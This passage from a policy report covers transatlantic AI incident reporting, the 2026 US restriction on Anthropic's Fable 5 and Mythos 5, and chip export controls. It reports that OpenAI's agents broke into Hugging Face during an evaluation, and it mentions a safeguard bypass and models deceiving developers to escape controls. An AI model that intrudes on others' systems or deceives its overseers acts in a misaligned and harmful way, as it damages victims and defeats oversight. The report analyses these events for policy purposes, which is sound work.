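Medicines regulators took years to get around such barriers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts have exchanged some confidential information under written commitments since 2003. In 2012 Congress authorised the FDA to share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments, and in 2017 the two sides signed a commitment covering full inspection reports. Negotiators might reach an AI arrangement faster by copying this example, although medicines regulators had the advantage of decades of experience with each other's inspections.

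Competition authorities use a quicker method. A company that plans a merger often signs a waiver allowing the American and European authorities to discuss its confidential documents. An AI developer could do the same for a test result or an incident report. Its consent would remove most of the trade-secret objection, though a government could still object on security grounds. But a developer may lack the merging company's incentive to consent, which is a fast decision from both authorities. If its agent has just hacked someone, it may want the authorities to share as little information as possible.

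Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could therefore probably warn American officials about a dangerous flaw in a widely used model, as long as it did not hand over the developer's file.

### Who must report an incident, and how fast

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show how they comply with the act, sets deadlines in days. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its own deadlines.

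| Rule | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
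| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Under the code, the period for reporting an incident starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The code also requires the developer to update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

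The two sets of rules also cover different events. California counts a loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls counts too, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an AI agent copied a German insurer's customer files without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have to report it to Brussels within five days, but not to California.

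Thurnherr's advice to share definitions of incidents therefore addresses a practical problem. Sharing definitions carries almost no risk, but agreeing on a common one is harder because the definition determines what companies must disclose. The participants in Paris made common standards for assessing and reporting serious incidents one of their priorities. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States and most EU countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Governments could use its categories even while their legal duties differ, much as hospitals in different countries use the same codes for diseases.

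None of these rules provides for sharing incident reports between the United States and Europe. SB 53 lets Californian officials forward a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Article 78 of the EU AI Act restricts what the AI Office can share. Developers in the United States have no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and the reporting system that Emil Michael is to build for the Super Intelligence Force does not yet exist.

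The EU has a rule of this kind for its own members. Under its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, operators of essential services must send their national authority an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If the incident affects other member states, the authority must tell them and ENISA without undue delay. A German authority would have to warn France about an attack on a power operator serving both countries, but the directive does not require it to warn the United States.

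Prosecutors already have a formal channel for exchanging information. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose parties include the United States, Germany, France and Britain, requires each country to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day to help with investigations of computer crime. Article 26 allows but does not require a country to send another party information from its own investigations without being asked. The convention deals with intentional crimes, so an investigator might first have to decide whether anybody intended what an AI agent did.

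Some information will come from employees. The governments that signed the Paris text plan secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, ABC Color reports. In November 2025, the Commission opened a tool for reporting violations of the AI Act. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or responsible colleagues, but not those who report to Brussels, so an engineer in San Francisco would take a risk in using the Commission's tool.

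### Two incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, the company had five days to report it, from 20 to 25 July. It is unclear what OpenAI told the AI Office, or when. The company might have argued that the duty did not apply, because the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation and the act covers models on the EU market. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for a late report, because its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August. In California, a 15-day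 reporting period would have ended on 4 August, but SB 53 probably did not cover an attack without injuries.

If the agents obtained personal data of people in the EU, EU data protection law would normally have required Hugging Face to notify a European authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The notice would have described the stolen data but not the attacker, whom Hugging Face could not yet name.

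A duty to notify a partner government would have changed little in this case. Even with a 24-hour limit, OpenAI's report would have come on 21 July, five days after the victim's own disclosure. OpenAI needed to recognise its agents' work sooner, and a duty to answer questions might have helped. If a European agency had sent the traces of the attack to the US government on 16 July, and developers had been given 48 hours to compare them with their logs, OpenAI might have identified its agents by 18 July, two days earlier than it did. Because European companies download software from the victim's platform, it would have been useful for investigators to know two days earlier whose logs to request.

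The case also shows that a reporting agreement would work better if it depended on where the affected systems and users are, rather than on the victim's nationality. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and a large presence in Paris. A duty to report attacks on "German" or "French" companies might not have covered it, although many of its users are European.

The other case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June, and the Australian government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. If someone had obtained credentials or personal records, they would have had that long to use them before the government could respond.

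Australia's membership in the Five Eyes did not produce an early warning, probably because governments can share through intelligence channels only what they already know, and the developer often learns of an AI incident first. This is a reason for Germany not to expect too much from closer ties with American intelligence. A German health insurer could wait just as long for a warning if the American government learned of the incident as late as the German government did.

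A delay of this kind has up to three parts: the time the responsible company takes to discover what happened, the time it takes to tell its own government, and the time that government takes to tell the partner. An agreement between governments limits only the third. With invented figures of 30 days for discovery, 5 for the company's report and 1 for the government's message, Australia would have received notice on day 36, 24 July, 48 days earlier than it did. If discovery had taken 80 days and the other two figures were unchanged, the notice would have arrived on day 86, two days later than the real one.

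The public dates do not show how the 84 days divide, so it is impossible to say how much time a notice duty would have saved. To work, such a duty would have to bind the developer as well as the governments, or the first government would have nothing to pass on. Notice would be faster still if the developer told the affected country directly and copied in its own government. The US government might dislike losing control over the message, but it could keep the right to add classified details later.

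Governments quickly accepted a duty to notify each other of nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet officials stayed silent until Swedish measurements revealed the radiation two days later. Five months after the accident, states adopted a convention requiring governments to notify other countries "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could harm them. The United States, Germany, France and Britain are parties. The convention leaves notice of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, because some governments would otherwise have refused to sign.

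An AI agreement could copy both features and make reporting voluntary for incidents in military systems. But AI incidents can be harder to detect than nuclear accidents. Other countries can measure the radiation from a nuclear accident, so a government that hides one will often be found out. An intrusion by an AI agent may leave traces only in the developer's logs and in the victim's system, where the victim may never look for them.

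### France's proposal for a G7 group

France tried to create a channel for the largest Western economies during its 2026 G7 presidency. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, met her G7 counterparts in September and October and asked them to set up a high-level group. The group would have assessed the safety of the most advanced models and exchanged information about risks and incidents.

Le Hénanff told the French Senate on 4 November that the United States was not prepared to issue a joint statement with the other six G7 countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to To Pontiki's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στην G7* (2026), which relays a Politico report. She regretted the refusal and said that France would go on with the other Europeans. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative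 on advanced AI safety* adds that France intends to use INESIA and the research institute Inria for this.

An anonymous White House official told Politico that the proposed group lacked clearly defined responsibilities and risked creating unnecessary bureaucracy. The official also pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together, as the administration's own way of promoting innovation and safe deployment.

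The complaint has some merit for testing. The international network already compares test methods, and it includes every G7 country except Germany and Italy, which the EU represents. A G7 group on testing would have repeated some of that work with fewer members. The complaint is weaker for incident data. The network was set up for measurement and evaluation, and no existing body gives the seven governments a regular way to tell each other that an AI agent has broken into a system. The Super Intelligence Force does not provide one either, since its announced mandate does not mention foreign governments.

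After a video conference of technology ministers on 20 October, France issued a summary in the name of the G7 presidency. According to the summary, ministers considered a dedicated high-level group and closer coordination on identifying risks and sharing incident data. A chair's summary does not need the other members' approval, so it does not commit them to anything.

Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December. If the American assessment is the review that the Super Intelligence Force began in October, it will end in mid-February 2027, when the United States will hold the G7 presidency and largely control the agenda. In that case, waiting for the assessment would leave the decision on the French proposal to the United States, which rejected it.

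Five days after the Senate hearing, the Paris meeting produced a broader political promise. The Élysée's text lists incident reporting among the areas that urgently need "tangible and immediate results". According to ABC Color, the signatories committed to strengthening early warnings and the notification of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control, and to studying a specific mechanism for international cooperation. The Dutch government published the text on Government.nl as a "diplomatic statement" titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

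*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the text was too weak. It is legally weak, but the companies' signatures may matter more for reporting incidents than an American government signature would have. OpenAI can tell the BSI about an attack on a German system without waiting for a G7 group. The danger is that each company decides alone what to disclose and when, and it will have the strongest reasons to say little about the worst incidents.

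### The incident channel between the United States and China

The US government was more willing to make an arrangement with China. American and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns on 20 September 2026, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese government's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Less than six weeks later, the White House official dismissed the French plan as bureaucracy.

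A difference in risk partly reconciles the two decisions. Rivals need a channel because each may mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese leaders might suspect the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. If the agent broke into a German grid instead, the German government would be unlikely to suspect an American attack, so Washington risks less by not informing it.

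A channel between two governments is also a smaller commitment than the French group. It needs a contact on each side and a rule about when to use it. It does not require joint assessments of American models, and the US government does not have to persuade six partners. A European proposal limited to incidents, with named contacts and no new committee, would be harder for the White House to reject on the grounds it gave in November. The administration might still reject it for other reasons, such as to keep European regulators from using incident reports against American companies. The BSI is the easier recipient because, unlike the AI Office, it could not fine a developer on the basis of such a report.

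The channel with China also shows the limits of such arrangements. American and Chinese defence officials already had ways to call each other in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon requested a call between the defence ministers that day, but China declined. Allies are much more likely to answer, but an official in Berlin who takes a call at night also needs to know which questions to ask and whom to wake. Agencies usually learn this through exercises, and a first joint exercise could follow the timeline of the Hugging Face attack.

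## Access to American frontier models

To find flaws in their own software, hospital engineers need more than warnings and test reports; they need a model that can search for those flaws, and they need it before attackers have one as good. Europeans already benefit when American companies use such models. If Microsoft uses one to repair Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer. But Microsoft will not check the control software of a Bavarian waterworks. Only someone with access to both that software and a capable model can check it.

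Testing institutes also need access, because a government that cannot examine a model has to rely on what the developer or the US government tells it. But each new user adds some risk of theft or misuse. This is a good reason to limit early access to selected defenders and testers, and the disputes of 2026 were mostly about who selects them.

### Project Glasswing and the offer to ENISA

In April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws before similar models spread. Most of the first partners were American agencies, companies and banks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

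EU bodies were not among them. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to get ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to one of its own models, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Office's enforcement powers would secure access to Mythos from August "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

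Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms. According to heise online, they had not settled how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Chatham House writes that a few days later the EU lost access to Mythos, which ENISA had been offered but had not yet started using.

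### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, which sent certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to immediately suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls the measure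 the first export control on specific AI models.

The government feared that foreign military intelligence services could obtain the models' hacking abilities. Officials had learned of the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, which yielded several software flaws and, in one case, code showing how to exploit the flaw. If Fable's safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account would have something close to Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments.

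The administration also distrusted the company. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Separately, American officials worried that some Mythos partners were too closely linked to China. They were reportedly referring to a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

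Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence. It said the flaws shown in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

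Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' method gave attackers little, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. It does not show that the next bypass would be equally harmless, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass. The government's position is harder to judge because it does not appear to have published its assessment.

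A ban by nationality was a poor fit for the danger, because it cut off British and German defenders and would not have stopped an American criminal. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to lift the ban, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, and other accounts put the number above 100. The ban probably took this form for legal reasons. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, but it has no obvious power to recall an AI model from the American market. Because the service could not identify foreign users, barring them had the same effect as a recall.

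### How access returned

The two models came back at different times, and the legal ban ended before everyone who wanted access had it.

| Date in 2026 | Legal position | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No special licence needed | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national | No customers | No customers |
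| 26 June | Mythos 5 exempt for listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's | Approved US organisations | No customers |
| 30 June | No special licence needed for either model | Approved US organisations | No customers |
| 1 July | No special licence needed for either model | Approved US organisations | The public |

Published accounts give different dates for the partial return of Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* gives 30 June, but Lutnick's letter approving it, which Semafor quotes, is dated 26 June, and Anthropic gives the same date. The Fund may have taken its date from Anthropic's post of 30 June, which covers both the partial return and the later letter. That letter also covered Fable and removed the licence requirement entirely, for Europeans as well as Americans.

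The end of the legal ban did not immediately give European agencies access to Mythos 5. They could lawfully receive the model, but on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access for its other Glasswing partners, domestic and international.

Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. If the company still cannot identify them, another such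 ban would again cut off access to the model for everyone.

### How an export rule reaches a hosted model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department cited two legal powers in the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could have applied for a licence through the bureau's website, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it ignored the letter.

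For these rules, a foreign national is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A German engineer in San Francisco with a green card could have used Fable under the directive, but a German colleague on a work visa could not. Companies incorporated outside the United States also count as foreign. A German bank's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware would not count as foreign, but it would still have had to deny staff on work visas access to the models.

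The directive applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule exists because an engineer who learns to build a sensitive machine in the United States can go home and build it there. The directive also covered foreign staff at Anthropic's customers, even if they never opened Anthropic's website. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned businesses to check their internal tools, since a sales or programming platform might automatically send an employee's request to a restricted model.

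This use of the rule is legally doubtful. A hosted model runs in the developer's data centres, and the user receives answers to prompts but never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model's technology. According to Mayer Brown, BIS itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have it.

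The government's best reply would probably concern distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. If Chinese developers can copy a model's abilities this way, access does transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review objects that the deemed-export rules exempt finished software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

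A court may never settle whether access to a model is an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. The bureau has since claimed more authority over remote use. In November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to the computing power of advanced chips, despite its earlier guidance that providing such power is not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule does not resolve the question for models, but European governments would be unwise to count on the courts. Anthropic obeyed the directive the same evening, even though it disagreed with it.

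The bureau can also use this power quickly. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval, and that the June letter had not gone through interagency review. American diplomats therefore had no formal opportunity to ask how the ban would affect allies. Kessler added that developers now know the bureau has "tools" it can use if they do not follow the voluntary procedure in the June executive order.

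### The trusted-partners talks at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the ban. At a dinner on 15 June, representatives of several member countries suggested to Lutnick that "trusted partners" should keep access to the most advanced American models. These partners could be countries or individual companies, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The allies argued that this access would help them defend themselves against China.

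The next day, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would refuse G7 allies access in order to protect the technology. On 17 June Emmanuel Macron nevertheless led talks on the idea with G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen told the meeting that American and European financial systems are interconnected, so both sides benefit if Europeans can safely use the best models.

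The talks do not seem to have produced a detailed plan. Anyone designing one would first have to decide whether to admit whole countries or individual organisations. If countries were admitted, a German hospital would qualify because Germany did, and thousands of organisations could join quickly. But the United States would be vouching for organisations it had never checked, and the Commission could hardly accept a list that included Germany but left out Hungary. If organisations were admitted individually, the Commerce Department could examine each one, though a small company that makes control systems for waterworks might wait a long time behind larger applicants such as banks. A workable compromise would let each government nominate organisations and the United States accept or reject them.

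The vetting could follow the approach in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which listed the approved organisations in an annex and let their foreign employees, such as a German citizen working for a listed American bank, use Mythos 5 without separate licences. An American citizen working for an unlisted bank in Frankfurt could not use it. Lutnick in effect trusted approved organisations to supervise their own staff. The same reasoning would apply to a German power company if American officials could check its owners, suppliers and the security of its systems. The dispute over the South Korean company suggests that they would look closely at links to China.

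Logging would be more sensitive. Developers need usage records to detect misuse, so Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days with Fable. But a defender's prompts may contain the code and weaknesses of a European payment system. If an American company stores them, a thief or an American intelligence service might obtain them. Storing the logs in Europe would only partly help, because the company's servers would still have to process each prompt. The partners could agree on short retention periods, a ban on using the logs for other purposes, and quick notice to the customer if anyone else demands them.

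Members would also need to know when they could lose access. Lutnick's condition that circumstances must not change is vague enough to cover almost anything. A useful agreement would treat a partner's misconduct differently from a fault in the model. If a Dutch company leaked its credentials, the United States could remove that company without cutting off the others. A flaw in a model's safeguards might justify restricting that model for everyone, but not restricting a second model that only vetted defenders use. In June the US government restricted Mythos 5 because of a bypass in Fable 5, so the partners lost access through no fault of their own.

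### What had reached Europe by December

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced a trusted-partners scheme with allies. Within the United States, the administration was deciding in July which companies and other organisations could use the latest frontier models, according to two people cited in CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. It is unclear whether the unpublished August testing framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

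Europeans instead got access case by case. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. This came more than three months after the first offer, and ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The ban explains only part of the delay, because no export licence was needed from 30 June, 72 days before the announcement. Anthropic and the EU were still arguing over the type and scope of access, and the White House's position on foreign institutions remained unclear.

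OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). But OpenAI reserved Astra's full cyber functions for a small group of testers, and it is not publicly known whether ENISA is one of them. The Next Web raises the same doubt about Mythos 5, because neither Anthropic nor the Commission has specified which version ENISA is testing. If ENISA has a version that refuses the most dangerous requests, it can test the safeguards but will learn much less about what the model can do without them.

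Britain's access was also uneven, since UK AISI tested Astra before its release but not Mythos 5.1. The Commission's September announcement covered only ENISA, not the BSI or other national agencies. ENISA does not run power grids or hospitals, so the benefit to their operators depends on how much of its findings ENISA may share.

A delay of a few months can eliminate a defender's head start. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access 76 days after the US government approved the first American organisations. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers get a comparable model 120 days after those organisations do, and that a company needs 60 days to find and repair its worst flaws. An American company that started on the first day would finish 60 days before attackers got the model. A European company that started 76 days later would finish on day 136, 16 days after attackers got it.

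EU law may shorten such delays, because the Commission can now enforce the AI Act's duties on developers. It is not known whether this power influenced Anthropic. But if the US government forbade an American company to give foreigners access to a model and the Commission demanded access, the company would probably obey its own government and keep the model out of the EU.

### Licence exceptions and advance notice

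A licence exception lets companies export a controlled item without applying for a licence each time, if they meet published conditions. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included one for companies from listed close allies, including Germany, France and Britain but not Poland. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. BIS formally removed it in November 2026, including the exception and the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Allies therefore have no existing exception to use if BIS issues another letter.

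Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish a control on advanced models in a temporary category of its export list, once it has identified the technical features that worry it. The bureau could attach an exception for approved defenders and testing institutes in allied countries. The exception would also have to apply to "is informed" letters, or the next letter could override it.

The United States would gain better-defended allies and fewer licence applications, and European customers would have less reason to look for other suppliers. The administration might refuse because an allied company could leak the model or let a Chinese partner use it. It would also lose a bargaining tool, since a published exception is harder than a private permission to withdraw from one country during a trade dispute. Kessler has told Congress that he does not think more regulation "equates to more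 national security", which suggests little interest in a detailed rule.

As a smaller concession, the US government could promise to tell allied governments before it restricts a model they use, and to hear their objections. Even a day's warning would let a hospital switch to another model. Allies might also have useful information. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, so its staff could have given Lutnick a second opinion on the bypass.

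American officials could reasonably object that a warning might leak, and that attackers would then rush to use the model before the restriction took effect. They may also not want to give foreign governments time to lobby against a security decision. An agreement could meet the first objection by letting the United States act immediately in an emergency, if it told its allies at the same time and consulted them within a few days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for options between inaction and a complete shutdown. Such options would make consultation much more useful, because allies could ask for a limited exception, such as continued access for a short list of defenders, instead of an end to the restriction.

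### A transatlantic working group

The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, to settle disputes over export controls before they cause more friction. The group would build on Pax Silica, the Trusted Tech Alliance and the agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules that the United States and the EU committed to pursue in their trade framework. In the Fund's view, existing export-control regimes cannot keep up with AI because they have too many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly.

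The United States would gain a forum in which to ask for something in return. The Fund argues that controls on frontier AI will not work without Germany, the Netherlands and other allies in the chip supply chain. A German minister would find it easier to defend export restrictions at home if German companies could rely on access to American models.

The administration could object that the group would be another committee, the same objection it made when it rejected France's proposal for a G7 group. It might also suspect that the Commission would use the meetings to defend the AI Act. The group would depend on an unfinished part of a trade framework, so it could stall in trade talks, as the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain did.

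A working group could not have stopped the June directive, because the Commerce Department did not formally consult even other American departments. It might have helped afterwards, when ENISA's negotiations dragged on over the terms of access. A standing group could prepare standard terms on logging, vetting and sharing findings before the next restricted model appears. This is less than the Fund hopes for, but it would save weeks and would not require the United States to give up any powers.

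### European models

Europeans could also build models that the US government cannot switch off. The French bank BNP Paribas and the developer Mistral began work on an alternative to Mythos before the ban, while ENISA was still waiting for access, according to The Next Web. Several European lawmakers called the June shutdown a "kill switch" and a reason for more independence. The German Marshall Fund considers full technological sovereignty neither achievable nor practical. It expects Europeans to make more use of their own systems for national-security data, while businesses stay with American ones.

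A European model somewhat weaker than Mythos would still be useful, because it could find many ordinary software flaws and let a power company's security staff keep working during an American ban. Testing institutes would still need access to American models, because they have to examine the models people actually use. European users can already turn to Chinese models, which reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, but few security agencies would want to run a power grid's code through them.

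The United States would also gain something from European models, because allies with their own tools could find flaws that American models miss and would need fewer exceptions. But American companies would lose sales, and the administration would lose some of its influence over who can use such tools. Attackers would also have more models to try to steal or misuse, especially if a European company published its weights.

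None of this formally requires the US government's consent, but European developers still depend on American-designed chips, whose export the Commerce Department also controls.

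## Chips, equipment and supply chains

European AI developers need American-designed chips, which can't be made without European machines. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. Inside these machines, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin, which give off extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Mirrors from Zeiss, also German, direct the light onto the silicon. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region has over 65% of the world market.

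The United States and the Netherlands both face limits on how they can use their positions in the chip supply chain. ASML makes parts of its light sources in San Diego, so Washington can claim authority over some exports from the Netherlands. The Dutch government could hurt American chip designers by withholding machines from TSMC, but ASML would lose one of its largest customers and European data centres would run short of chips. In practice, Dutch leverage is narrower and comes from Washington's aim of keeping advanced machines out of China, which is much easier if Dutch officials refuse the export licences.

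A ban on AI chip sales also affects a country sooner than a ban on sales of lithography machines. Within months of losing access to chips, the country has trouble filling new data centres, but it may not notice the loss of lithography machines until its factories fall behind years later.

### How a joint control works

Officials first have to describe the item precisely enough for an exporter to know whether the rule applies. Under the American rules, an AI chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800. Companies have an incentive to design around a fixed threshold. After the first American rules came out in 2022, Nvidia made chips for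 China that stayed just under the limits, and the government had to rewrite the rules a year later.

Exporters apply for a licence to sell equipment on a government's control list. Two governments with identical lists can still undermine each other if one refuses a sale and the other approves a similar one, so they need to compare decisions as well as lists. They also have to check who owns the end user, what it wants the equipment for, and whether it has a building that could house the equipment.

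Enforcement continues after the sale. Suppose a distributor in Leipzig buys 500 servers and sends 200 of them to a trading company in Malaysia, which sells them to China. The American manufacturer's records show a lawful sale to Germany, while German customs has a declaration of an export to Malaysia. Investigators need both records to trace the servers, and may need Malaysian permission to visit the trading company's address and count them.

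### The Dutch precedent

The Netherlands and the United States have coordinated lithography controls since the first Trump administration, with Washington usually moving first.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | After American lobbying, the Dutch government does not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on its own |
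| January 2023 | American, Dutch and Japanese officials agree on controls but do not publish the terms |
| September 2023 | A Dutch licence requirement begins for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV |
| October 2023 | The United States extends its own controls to two older ASML models bound for certain Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | The Dutch government takes over the licensing of those two models |
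| April 2025 | Dutch licensing expands to some measuring and inspection equipment |

The Dutch government used a provision of EU export law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. It did not need the other 26 members to agree, and Germany could use the same provision for German components.

Aligning with US export controls also let the Dutch government keep making its own licensing decisions. The American "foreign direct product rule" can require a US licence for goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024, the United States extended that rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. If a government refuses to align, American officials may therefore decide on its companies' exports anyway.

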